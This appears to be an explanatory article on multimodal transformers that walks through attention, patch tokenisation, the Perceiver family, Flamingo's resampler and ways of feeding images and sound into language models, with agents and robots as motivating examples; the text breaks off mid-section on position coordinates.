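# Multimodal transformers: one architecture for text, images, sound and action, and what it means for agents

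## What is a multimodal transformer?

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that uses one design to handle several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and robot movements. Researchers call each kind of data with its own structure a modality. A sentence is a sequence of words, a photograph is a grid of coloured dots, a recording is a long series of air-pressure readings, and a robot arm's position is a short list of joint angles. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translating English into German and French.

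For most of the 2010s, engineers used different types of network for images, text and speech. For images, they used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. For text, they used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a running summary from each step to the next. For speech, they used either recurrent networks or convolutional networks that slide filters along time instead of space.

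Built-in assumptions like these reduce what a network has to learn from data, but they also tie it to one sensor. *Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when the inputs change. With two cameras instead of one, someone has to decide how and where to merge the two pictures. With a microphone added, the two-dimensional grid is no longer obviously helpful. A laser scanner of the kind self-driving cars carry produces a cloud of points in space with no regular grid. It makes little sense to join a sound wave to a photograph and run both through a convolutional network, so engineers built a separate network for each sensor and had to decide again for each application at what stage to combine the results.

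### Tokens and self-attention

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector, which is a list of numbers. For text, software splits the sentence into words and pieces of words. The English-German system of Vaswani and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 37,000 such pieces. A table learned in training then gives each piece its own vector, called an embedding, which is 512 numbers long in their standard model. Later steps don't depend on the vector having come from a word, so a transformer can take in anything that can be turned into a sequence of vectors of the right length. This made the design attractive outside language.

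The central operation is self-attention, by which every token gathers information from every other token in the same sequence. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, using the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), which is large when two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The token's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights. In symbols:

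softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence, one row per token, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. QKᵀ is a square table with one score for every pair of tokens.

Suppose a token's scaled scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first token contributes most and the others still count. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in this range. Without it, scores for random vectors with 64 components would typically be about eight times larger, and scores of 16, 8 and 0 would put almost all the weight on the first token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this makes training harder, because small changes to the network then barely alter the output.

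A transformer runs several of these operations side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different relations between tokens. A small ordinary neural network then processes each token separately. Together these steps form a layer, and the model stacks many layers. Two words at opposite ends of a paragraph can influence each other within a single layer, whereas in a recurrent network the signal has to pass through every step in between without being lost. A transformer can also process all tokens in parallel, which suits modern chips.

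### Order has to come from outside

The formula doesn't use a token's position. Shuffling the words of a sentence moves the scores to different cells of the table but doesn't change their values, so each word gets the same vector as before. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would therefore be the same input.

A transformer needs a position encoding to take account of the order of its tokens. This is a vector that depends only on a token's place, and the network adds it to the token's embedding. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves of many lengths, so that the short waves separate neighbouring words and the long ones separate distant words. They also tried letting the network learn a vector for each position, with nearly identical results. The same method works for other kinds of data. A pixel can have a code for its row and column, and a video frame can also have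 one for time. Another tag can mark which modality a token came from.

A transformer therefore gets information about the image grid from its input rather than its architecture. Jaegle and colleagues tested the difference on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. They attached to each pixel a code for its original position, then shuffled the pixels. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fell from 73.5% to 39.4%. It still had the position codes, but its filters combine neighbouring pixels, which were now unrelated. A plain transformer scored 57.0% both before and after the shuffle. That accuracy was poor, though, and the transformer worked on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels because full-size images would have needed too much computation.

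### The price of comparing everything with everything

Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a sequence of n tokens needs n² scores. A sentence of 50 tokens needs only 2,500. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that a self-attention layer needs computation on the order of n²·d, where d is the length of the token vectors, while a recurrent layer needs n·d². Attention therefore needs less computation when the sequence is shorter than the vectors, as is nearly always the case for sentences.

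Treating every pixel of a photograph as a token requires a lot of computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in vision research but much smaller than a phone photo, has 50,176 pixels. One self-attention operation would compute 50,176², or about 2.5 billion, scores. A modest model with 12 layers of 12 heads would need about 360 billion scores for a single image. Raw sound has the same problem, since one second at standard sampling rates contains around 50,000 readings.

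Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by making the tokens bigger. Their Vision Transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 14 across and 14 down.

| Tokens made from a 224 × 224 image | Number of tokens | Pairs per self-attention operation |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 50,176 | about 2.5 billion |
| Patches of 16 × 16 pixels | 196 | 38,416 |

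The patches reduce the number of tokens 256-fold, to 196, and the number of token pairs more than 65,000-fold, so attention takes little compute. Each patch holds 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours), and one learned matrix turns them into a token vector, which in the smallest of the three models is also 768 numbers long. The network adds one extra token, whose final vector it uses to classify the image, and then processes all the tokens as a standard transformer would.

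How much the model lost by giving up the convolutional assumptions depended on the amount of training data. The large version reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet after training on ImageNet alone, a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. The same network reached 85.2% after pretraining on 14 million images and 87.1% after pretraining on about 300 million. The largest version, with some further refinements, reached 88.55%, ahead of the best comparable convolutional network at 87.54%, and took about a quarter of the computing time to pretrain. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive bias", the usual term for assumptions built into a design. This is useful for photographs, which exist by the hundred million, but less clearly so for touch readings or robot movements, because nobody has collections of that size.

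Position information improved the Vision Transformer's score only modestly. In a quick test with only five labelled examples per category, the model scored 61.4% with no information about the patches' order or position, and 64.2% when they were numbered from first to last. Giving each patch its row and column instead did no better (64.0%), so the network evidently learned the layout from the data.

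Cutting an image into patches reduces the number of pairs, but that number still grows with the square of the number of patches. Doubling the image's width and height raises the number of patches from 196 to 784 and the number of pairs sixteen-fold, to about 615,000. Jaegle and colleagues also objected that cutting the input into patches relies on the assumption that it is a grid, so the method doesn't work for a cloud of laser points. Their Perceiver instead compresses any input into a small, fixed number of vectors. Most later designs for images, sound and video address the n² problem in some way, and they differ in what they give up to do so.

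### One design, or one set of weights?

"One model for everything" can refer to two easily confused claims. The weaker is that the same design, meaning the arrangement of layers and operations, works for text, images, sound and other modalities if it is trained separately for each. The stronger is that a single trained network can handle all the modalities at once with the same weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training.

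Almost all the early evidence was for the weaker claim, that the same architecture can be trained separately on different kinds of data. Jaegle and colleagues trained separate Perceiver networks on photographs, video clips with sound, and three-dimensional shapes, using essentially the same architecture each time. The network that classified photographs could not process sound. The network trained on the pictures and soundtracks of video clips together was a partial exception, since it handled two modalities with one set of weights, though for a single task. The Vision Transformer likewise shares its basic architecture with translation systems but cannot translate text.

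A shared design saves engineering work, because engineers can use the same code and training techniques for every modality and optimise for one kind of chip. Only a model with shared weights could use what it has learned from text to interpret a picture, and only such a model risks getting worse at one modality when trained on another. Success with a shared design is therefore weak evidence that shared weights will also work well.

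*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the Chinese company Tencent, lists dozens of recent open models of the stronger kind. LongCat-Next, from April 2026, takes in and produces text, images and sound. Developers disagree about how to build such models, particularly over whether to train on all modalities from the first step or to add the others to a finished language model. Many of the models in the survey are trained as one system but still pass images through a separate vision network before the main transformer.

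### Agents and their senses

An agent is a system that turns a stream of observations into actions. An image classifier is not an agent, because it just takes a picture and returns a label. An agent's actions change what it observes next, so errors can build up and a late answer may be wrong. A program that operates a web browser is an agent, with screenshots as observations and clicks as actions. A robot is also an agent, and some robots now run on vision-language-action models, which are transformers that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

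The case for combining several modalities is strongest in robotics. Jaegle and colleagues point out that animals process sight, hearing, touch and proprioception (the sense of where one's own limbs are) simultaneously. A robot fetching a mug from a crowded shelf also needs several kinds of input. The instruction specifies which mug, and the camera locates it until the gripper closes in and blocks the view. Touch sensors then have to register whether the mug is slipping, and joint readings have to supply the position of the hand, which the camera can give only roughly. None of these signals can replace the others, and the robot has to interpret them together, because a slip calls for a tighter grip if the mug is in the air but for little if it is already on the table. The robot has to do all this while its arm is moving, and the number of token pairs that attention compares grows with the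 square of the number of tokens. Three cameras at 196 patches each produce 588 tokens and about 346,000 pairs. Keeping the last ten frames from each camera, so that the robot has some record of what just happened, raises this to 5,880 tokens and nearly 35 million pairs, even without touch or sound.

The leading general-purpose models of late 2026 take in more kinds of data than they produce. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts text and images and returns text, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. GPT-6 Astra does the same and doesn't support audio or video, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. OpenAI's *All models* page lists separate models for images and live conversation alongside the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* describes a transformer with a wider range, which takes text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound.

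## How does the Perceiver take in any kind of data?

The Perceiver, which Jaegle and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, compresses its whole input into a small, fixed number of vectors called the latent array. A deep transformer then processes only these vectors, so a larger input adds computation to the compression step but not to the transformer.

### Reading a large input with a small array

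The input to a Perceiver is a list of M vectors. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives M = 50,176, one vector per pixel. The latent array has N vectors, and the engineer chooses N. For ImageNet, Jaegle and colleagues used 512 latent vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The network learns their starting values in training and uses the same ones for every image.

Cross-attention, in which one set of vectors gathers information from another, connects the two arrays. It uses the same formula as self-attention, but the queries come from the latents, while the keys and values come from the input. For each latent, the network computes a weighted average of the values of all 50,176 pixels and adds it to the latent. There is one query per latent, so the output always has 512 vectors, whether the input has a thousand elements or a million.

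The table of scores now has M·N cells instead of M². The latents then exchange information through ordinary self-attention, which needs only N² scores per layer.

| Operation | Size of the score table | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention among all pixels | 50,176 × 50,176 | about 2.5 billion |
| Cross-attention from latents to pixels | 512 × 50,176 | about 25.7 million |
| Self-attention among latents | 512 × 512 | 262,144 |

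A Perceiver's single read of the input needs 98 times fewer attention scores than one layer of full self-attention, and the difference grows with depth. A plain transformer with L layers needs about L·M² scores for M inputs, while a Perceiver that reads its input once into N latents needs M·N + L·N². Each extra layer adds 2.5 billion scores to a plain transformer over pixels but only 262,144 to a Perceiver, where the number doesn't depend on image size.

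The Set Transformer (Lee et al., 2019) had already used a small learned array, but each of its blocks maps the input to that array and then back to full size. The compute for every layer therefore depends on the size of the input, and the total grows as L·M·N for L layers, M input elements and N array elements. The Perceiver stays in the small array, which makes very deep networks practical.

A single read may miss details, so the best ImageNet model reads the image eight times, with six layers of self-attention after each read. The queries for later reads come from latents that already hold information about the image, so what the network takes in next can depend on what it has already read. Accuracy was 78.0% with the reads spread through the network this way, 76.7% with a single read, and 73.7% with all eight reads at the start, before any self-attention. The 1.3-point gain over a single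 read took about 75% more computation, and the team dropped repeated reading in its next model because it slowed training so much.

The eight rounds also share weights. Rounds two to eight use the same cross-attention weights, and every round uses the same six self-attention layers. Sharing cut the model from 326 million weights to 45 million without changing the amount of computation. It also raised accuracy on new images from 72.9% to 78.0%, although accuracy on the training images fell from 87.7% to 79.5%. The larger gap without sharing suggests that the network had memorised its training examples. Jaegle and colleagues attribute this overfitting to the network's flexibility. A network that makes few assumptions can fit the training data in many ways, most of which don't work on new data.

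### Position codes and modality tags

Cross-attention, like self-attention, ignores the order of its input, so each pixel's vector must include its position. The Perceiver encodes position with Fourier features, a version of the sine and cosine codes in the original transformer. It scales each coordinate x to run from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other, then computes sin(fπx) and cos(fπx) for 64 frequencies f, evenly spaced from 1 to 112. The highest frequency that a row of 224 pixels can represent is 112, half the number of pixels. Including x itself, this gives 129 numbers per coordinate, or 258 for both. The three colour values bring each pixel's vector to 261 numbers.

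Other data needs a different number of coordinates. Sound has one (time), and video has three (height, width and time). To mix modalities in one input, the Perceiver also needs vectors of equal length and a way to tell sound from video. A learned tag on each element provides both. In the audio-video model, each video element gets a tag of four numbers, and each sound element gets a longer tag that pads it to the same length. The engineer then puts all the elements in one list.

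### Images, point clouds and video with sound

The Perceiver scored 78.0% on ImageNet, about level with published scores for the convolutional ResNet-50 (77.6%) and the base version of the Vision Transformer (77.9%). All three were trained without extra images. The best network trained on the same data scored 86.5% at the time.

The team also ran the shuffled-pixel test on the Perceiver and the Vision Transformer. In this test, every pixel keeps the code for its original position.

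| Network | Normal images | Shuffled images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 39.4% |
| Vision Transformer | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Perceiver, Fourier positions | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Perceiver, learned positions | 70.9% | 70.9% |

The Vision Transformer lost 15 points because the shuffle filled each of its patches with pixels from all over the picture. The Perceiver's score could not have changed, because it still received the same set of tagged pixels. The test therefore measures the other networks more than the Perceiver.

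The last row is a harder test. Jaegle and colleagues replaced the coordinates with codes that started out random, so the network had to learn from the photographs alone which pixels were neighbours. Accuracy fell to 70.9%. Part of the drop came from reading the image only once instead of eight times, because eight reads made training unstable with learned codes. But a single-read model with Fourier features scored 76.7%, so the missing coordinates probably account for about six of the seven points. The Perceiver's architecture has no image grid, but the model clearly benefits when engineers supply one with the data.

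Point clouds, unlike images, have no grid. ModelNet40 contains about 12,000 three-dimensional shapes in 40 categories, each given as roughly 2,000 points in space. The Perceiver classified 85.7% of the test shapes correctly. The researchers also arranged the points in a random grid and gave them to networks built for images. The best Vision Transformer reached 78.9% and ResNet-50 reached 66.3%. A plain transformer reached 82.1%. PointNet++, a network designed for point clouds, did better than the Perceiver, at 91.9%, with the help of extra geometric features and more elaborate ways of varying the training data.

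The test closest to an agent's situation used AudioSet, a collection of 1.7 million ten-second video clips with 527 labels for sounds such as speech or engines. The score is mean average precision, which measures, from 0 to 100, how well a network ranks the right clips for each label. The Perceiver received 1.28 seconds at a time, as 12,544 small blocks of video and 480 short segments of raw sound. It scored 38.3 from sound alone, 25.8 from video alone and 43.5 from both. With some tuning and the sound converted to a spectrogram (a chart of which frequencies are loud at each moment), it reached 44.2.

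A system by Fayek and Kumar that runs a separate network on each modality and joins the results late scored 46.2. It practically tied with the Perceiver on single modalities, with both scoring 38.4 from sound, and 25.7 against 25.8 from video. The separate networks therefore had an advantage only when sound and video were combined. This is awkward for the Perceiver, whose supposed strength was combining modalities freely from the first layer.

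The combined score also depended on how the researchers trained the model. For each training example, they blanked out the entire video with a probability of 30%. Without this, the raw-sound model scored 39.7 on sound and video together, only 1.4 points above the 38.3 it got from sound alone. With it, the score was 43.5, so most of the gain over sound alone came from the change in training. The spectrogram version improved similarly, from 39.9 to 43.2. The likely reason is that video supplies 26 times as many input elements as sound but is less informative about the labels, so the network fits accidental details of the pictures and makes too little use of the sound. When the video is sometimes missing, the network has to learn to use the sound. Jaegle and colleagues offered this explanation cautiously and didn't test it separately.

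### Perceiver IO: a query for every output

The original Perceiver averages its latents and converts the average into scores for a list of labels. It can name the object in a photograph, but it can't return a value for every pixel or fill in several missing words. *Perceiver IO* (Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit by also using cross-attention at the output.

For each output, the engineer builds an output query, a vector that describes the output to produce. The query gathers information from the latents, and a small network turns the result into the answer. For a missing word, the query is a learned code for the word's position. For the movement of a pixel between two video frames, it contains the pixel's colour and coordinates. With O outputs, this step needs O·N scores, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of outputs.

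No output depends on any other output, so the network can compute as few of them as needed. In one experiment, the model had to reproduce video clips with their sound and label, more than 800,000 values per clip. During training it computed only 512 pixels, 512 sound samples and the label for each clip, and this was enough to learn the task.

The results on text are the most striking, because transformers were designed for text. A language model normally works on tokens, which make the sequence about four times shorter than the raw bytes that a computer uses to store the characters. On 2,048 bytes, each layer of full self-attention needs 16 times as many scores as on 512 tokens. Perceiver IO reads the bytes into 256 latents and avoids most of that cost. The comparison was with BERT, Google's widely used text transformer of 2018, on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks:

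| Model | Input | Layers | Computation (billions of operations) | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 512 tokens | 12 | 109 | 81.1 |
| BERT, shrunk to fit the budget | 2,048 bytes | 6 | 130 | 71.5 |
| Perceiver IO | 2,048 bytes | 26 | 113 | 81.0 |
| Larger Perceiver IO | 2,048 bytes | 40 | 241 | 81.8 |

With similar computation, Perceiver IO on bytes matched BERT on tokens and beat BERT on bytes by almost ten points. It had nearly twice as many weights as the standard BERT (201 million against 110 million), because the researchers matched the models on computation rather than size. One Perceiver IO trained on eight GLUE tasks together, with a separate output query for each, averaged 81.8, against 81.0 for eight networks trained separately. This slightly favours sharing weights across tasks, but all eight tasks were in one modality, text.

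Some of the most specialised networks in computer vision were built for optical flow, the task of estimating how far each pixel moves between two frames. They compare regions explicitly and refine their estimates at several scales. Perceiver IO has no built-in mechanism for either. On the two versions of Sintel, a test based on an animated film, its average error was 1.81 and 2.42 pixels, slightly better than the 1.95 and 2.57 of the specialist network RAFT. On KITTI, which consists of real driving scenes, RAFT did better, with an error of 4.23 against Perceiver IO's 4.98. The synthetic training images came with settings tuned for RAFT, so if anything the comparison favoured RAFT.

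The researchers also tested Perceiver IO inside an agent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a transformer to process a list of up to 512 units on the map. The researchers replaced that transformer with a Perceiver IO that had only 32 latents. The agent still won 87% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, and the new component needed less than a third of the computation. Training didn't get faster, because that component wasn't the slow part. The rest of AlphaStar stayed in place, so the experiment didn't show that a Perceiver can play the game by itself.

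### How general is the design?

The attention layers stayed nearly the same from one kind of data to the next, but much around them changed. Engineers cut video into blocks of two frames by 8 by 8 pixels and raw sound into runs of 128 samples, because a clip of 32 full frames has about 1.6 million pixels, and even attention that scales as M·N takes a lot of compute at that size. They used different position codes and different ways of varying the training examples for each modality, changed the number of reads and layers, and designed the output queries for each task. Jaegle and colleagues acknowledged that the position codes and data variation still needed work.

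Three versions of Perceiver IO show how much this knowledge helps on ImageNet. With learned positions, which gave it no information about the layout of an image, the model reached 72.7% accuracy. With coordinates it reached 79.0%. Adding one convolutional layer in front, a kind of component the design was meant to make unnecessary, raised this to 82.1%. After pretraining on 300 million images, the model reached 86.4% with the convolution and 84.5% without it, so the gap narrowed from about three points to two. More data makes up for some of the missing assumptions, as it did for the Vision Transformer.

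The Perceiver's generality also requires more computation. *Perceiver IO* reports 407 billion operations per image for the version that scores 79.0%, and 4.1 billion for a ResNet-50 that scores 78.6%. Some authors count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, so the true ratio could be about fifty rather than a hundred, which is still large. The Perceiver needs much less computation than a plain transformer on the same pixels, but far more than a network that exploits the pixel grid.

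The latents also lose information. The video-reproduction experiment measured this by reducing the number of latents from 784 to 392 and then to 196. Video quality hardly changed, but the sound held up only at 392 latents and got much worse at 196, with a squared error about 13 times larger. The modalities also compete for space in the latents. When training was weighted towards picture and sound, the model identified the action in the clip only about 10% of the time. Putting more weight on the label raised accuracy to 45% but made the picture worse. Whoever trains a model with a single bottleneck for all senses therefore has to decide what matters, and that decision could harm an agent's performance if a large video stream crowds out a weak but important signal, such as a faint sound or a light touch.

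All of this concerns a shared design and not shared weights, since the text, optical-flow and StarCraft networks were separate.

### Perceiver AR and the training signal

The Perceiver never became the standard design for language models, partly because its latents conflict with how those models are trained. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time and predict each token from the ones before it. During training, they predict every token of a text in parallel, so the network has to block each prediction from using later tokens. A Perceiver's latents mix the whole input, including the tokens the model is supposed to predict.

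Hawthorne, Jaegle and colleagues (2022) solved this in *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* by assigning one latent to each of the last N tokens. Each latent can gather information only from its own token and earlier ones, and the same restriction applies when the latents exchange information. The amount of computation is still M·N + L·N², so the model can use a long history. In a speed test with six layers, a standard transformer ran out of memory beyond 2,048 tokens, while Perceiver AR handled up to about 65,000.

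It used that history accurately, at least on an artificial task. Trained on 131,072-token sequences whose second half mirrored the first, it reproduced the second half of 12 new sequences without error. It also set a record on a collection of old books, with a perplexity of 28.9 against 33.2 for the best earlier model. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) But long memory contributed little to that record. The researchers saw no benefit on those books from more than about 2,000 tokens of history. On a larger private collection, going from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens improved perplexity only from 14.88 to 14.56.

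Perceiver AR gets a weaker training signal than a standard transformer. A standard transformer keeps one vector per token throughout the network and makes a prediction at every position, so a text of 8,192 tokens provides about 8,192 training examples. Perceiver AR with 1,024 latents gets only 1,024 from the same text. When Hawthorne and colleagues trained it on a small version of the copying task with 1,024 latents and 64 sequences at a time, its accuracy was under 1%. It succeeded when they doubled either the number of latents or the number of sequences. The weaker signal is a serious drawback for a company that wants its model to learn as much as possible from each document. The design also helped little with text, where tokens had already shortened the sequences.

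### Flamingo turns the Perceiver into an adapter

The latent array was more successful as a component. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue et al., 2022) connected a trained vision network to a trained language model and kept the weights of both fixed. Between the two networks is a Perceiver Resampler, a small transformer with 64 learned latents. The vision network converts a picture, or a video sampled at one frame per second, into a grid of features. The latents gather information from these features by cross-attention, and the Resampler outputs 64 visual tokens regardless of the number of features.

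New cross-attention layers inside the language model then let the text tokens gather information from the 64 visual tokens. The network multiplies the output of each new layer by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at zero, so at the start of training the new layers contribute nothing and the language model behaves exactly as before. This allowed a language model that had never processed an image to learn about pictures without losing its ability to handle text.

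Alayrac and colleagues used the smallest Flamingo model to compare the resampler with two alternatives of the same size, a plain transformer and a simple network that processes each feature separately. The model's overall score was 70.7 with the resampler, 66.7 with the transformer and 66.6 with the simple network. The resampler's advantage over the transformer was largest on the two video tests and almost zero on one set of questions about still images (55.8 against 55.6). This makes sense because video produces far more features to condense. The full-size Flamingo, with 32 examples in its prompt, beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 tasks.

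*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, presents Flamingo as the typical example of a frozen language model with learned visual adapters. In Flamingo, a network built for images processes the raw data first. The Perceiver no longer handles raw data itself, and its latents only shorten the image network's output.

### The trouble with reading small print

Developers soon disagreed about whether even a resampler was a good idea. Idefics2, an open model that accepts images and text, used one to condense each image into 64 tokens. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) reported that more tokens brought no gain, with an average score of 71.7 for 64 tokens and 71.2 for 128. Its successor, Idefics3, dropped the resampler the same year because, according to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024), 64 tokens were too few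 for reading text in images.

This is plausible given how many pixels each token represents. Idefics2 accepted images of up to 980 by 980 pixels, so at full size each token represented about 15,000 pixels, an area that can hold several words of a scanned page. Idefics3 cuts a large image into tiles of 364 by 364 pixels and uses 169 tokens for each, or about 784 pixels per token. It merges each group of four neighbouring tokens into one, a simple operation that keeps the layout of the page.

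The number of tokens may not be the only problem. *NVLM* (2024), which introduces a family of large open models, reports that a resampler helped with describing natural photographs but hurt the transcription of scanned documents. It attributes this to the way latents mix information from different patches, which can destroy the spatial order that reading depends on. In *xGen-MM (BLIP-3)* (2024), the resampler also scored lower on reading text, but it scored higher in other areas and overall. The resampler loses fine spatial detail, which hardly matters for describing "a dog on a beach" but matters a lot for reading an invoice, or for a software agent that has to find a small button in a screenshot.

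### Why language models kept full self-attention

Many open models now place image tokens directly into the text sequence, and every layer of the language model processes the two together. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens per image and InternVL3.5 uses 256 for a single view. Neither model uses learned latents. *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (2025) lists a maximum of 16,384 tokens per image for Qwen2-VL.

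*NVLM* attributes the appeal of this approach mainly to its simplicity. Once a small network has converted image features into vectors of the right length, the language model needs no new layers, and the same weights process words and pictures. The approach also extends easily to models that produce images or sound as well as text. Because the image isn't condensed beforehand, the model can look up a particular patch when a question requires it.

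To measure how much this slows training, the developers trained two versions of a 34-billion-weight model on high-resolution images. One put all the image tokens into the text sequence, for a total of 2,816 tokens. The other kept the sequence at 1,024 tokens and took in the image through cross-attention, without a resampler. The first processed 28.8 training examples per second and the second 50.6. The longer sequence has 7.6 times as many pairs of tokens, but training took only 1.8 times as long because comparing pairs is only part of a transformer's computation. At lengths of a few thousand tokens, then, the n² growth in computation that motivated the Perceiver slows training but doesn't make it impractical.

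The extra tokens also help when detail matters. An NVLM model that puts image tokens in the text sequence scored 52.9 on questions about documents when it used 256 tokens for a low-resolution image, and 87.4 when it used up to 1,792 tokens for a high-resolution version. On MMMU, a test of college-level reasoning about images, its score rose only from 50.9 to 52.0.

Learned queries remain useful when the number of inputs varies but the next network needs a fixed number. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) describes MetamerGen, an image-generation system from January 2026 that uses 32 learned queries to condense image features for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Inputs also vary between robots, which have different joints and sensors. In *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1*, Singh, Pooranakumaran and colleagues (2026) built a robot encoder in which eight learned queries read 217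 tokens from the camera, the joints and the force sensor.

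## How do images and sound enter and leave a transformer?

A transformer's layers process only vectors of one fixed length. A multimodal model must therefore convert pixels and sound into such vectors and, if it produces images or speech as well as text, convert vectors back into pixels and sound. For input, developers use three main methods: a pretrained vision network, a light layer that processes raw image patches, and a codebook that replaces patches with symbols. The example in this section is a photograph of a mug on a shelf, with 512 by 512 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers in total.

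### A pretrained encoder and a projection

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the model LLaVA by joining two finished networks with a single matrix. The image features came from CLIP, a Vision Transformer that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, and they went to a language model called Vicuna. In the next version, LLaVA-1.5, software shrinks the mug photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, and CLIP cuts it into 576 patches of 14 by 14. CLIP returns 1,024 numbers for each patch, but the language model's word vectors have 5,120, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), so a projection layer has to convert one into the other. In the original LLaVA this was one multiplication:

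H = W·Z

Z holds the CLIP features, W is the learned matrix, and H holds the resulting visual tokens. The language model then processes these tokens and the words of the question ("What colour is the mug?") as one sequence.

Training takes little compute because both large networks are already trained. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 pictures with captions. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 questions and answers about pictures, and kept CLIP fixed throughout. GPT-4 had written those questions and answers from captions and object coordinates, without access to the pictures. An and colleagues report that encoders are still the dominant choice in 2026, and their examples include Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemma 4.

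The drawback is that the language model gets only what the encoder passes on. CLIP learned features that help match images to captions, so they may miss details that captions rarely mention, such as a hairline crack in a handle. These features are also a poor basis for generating images, which requires exact colours and edges. BAGEL, a 2025 model that both interprets and produces images, therefore passes each input image through two networks. A vision transformer captures the content, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a small grid of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild it. Using both roughly doubles the number of visual tokens, as *PixelUMM* (Wei, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out.

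### Raw patches

Adept AI's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* (2023) describes an ordinary language-model transformer without an image encoder. One learned matrix converts each image patch into a vector, which takes the place of a word's embedding. The patches follow each other row by row, with a special newline token after each row, so the model can process images of any size. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, Fuyu-8B scored 74.2, against 80 for a larger LLaVA-1.5. Apple's *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of input layer, with an image of 224 by 224 pixels divided into 256 patches of 588 numbers each.

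NEO, the model in *From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses two small convolutional layers to turn an image into tokens. The first layer turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a vector, and the second merges each group of four neighbouring vectors into one token. Each token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the mug photograph becomes 256 tokens.

In NEO, the transformer's early layers do the encoder's work. The team started with a trained language model and put new layers in front of it, twelve in the smaller version and six in the larger. They first trained the new layers, the patch layers and some added attention weights on 345 million image-caption pairs, while keeping the original language model fixed. Later they trained everything together. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) extends the design to several images and video in a successor, NEO-ov. Fan, Diao and colleagues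 (2026), in *From Pixels to Actions*, use the same patch layers in a robot. They call their model "native" because it has no separately trained vision network, whereas other researchers use the word for models trained on several modalities from the start.

PixelUMM, an NVIDIA model from September 2026, again uses a single linear layer, with smaller patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 1,024 tokens for the mug photograph. Each patch holds 768 numbers and each token vector holds 4,096, so this step can keep all the detail.

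### A codebook of visual symbols

A language model chooses each word from a fixed list, and a codebook provides a similar list for images. The method comes from an image compressor called the VQ-VAE, short for vector-quantised variational autoencoder:

1. An encoder network compresses the photograph into a grid of vectors.
2. For each vector z, software finds the nearest entry in a learned table e₁, e₂, …, that is, the k for which ‖z − eₖ‖ is smallest.
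3. The transformer receives only the number k and looks up an embedding for it, as it would for a word.
4. To produce a picture, a decoder network takes the chosen table entries and rebuilds the pixels.

Step 2 is a form of rounding. If the table contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (0.8, 0.3) becomes (1, 0), and the difference between them is permanently lost.

In 2024, Meta's Chameleon applied this to a single transformer that reads and writes text and images. *Emu3* (2024) extended the approach to video. Its codebook has 32,768 entries, and each code covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the mug photograph becomes 4,096 codes. Each code takes 15 bits, so the whole picture takes 7,680 bytes, about a hundredth of the raw data. When the team compressed and rebuilt test videos at this resolution, the typical error was about 19 on the 0 to 255 colour scale (a signal-to-noise ratio of 22.69 decibels).

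*Emu3.5* (2025) describes a larger codebook of 131,072 entries and a better compressor, which uses a quarter as many codes per image and still reconstructs images more accurately. An optional second decoder produces images at twice the resolution and improves small text and faces. But it works from the same codes, so much of the added detail probably comes from what it learned about typical letters and faces. That may be fine for an illustration, but an agent that has to read a label needs the letters in the original image.

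### Position in time, height and width

If NEO numbered the 256 tokens of the mug photograph in reading order, horizontal neighbours would be one step apart and vertical neighbours sixteen. NEO instead gives every token three coordinates:

| Token | Time | Height | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | rises with each word | 0 | 0 |
| Image patch | same for the whole image | row | column |
| Video patch | rises with each frame | row | column |

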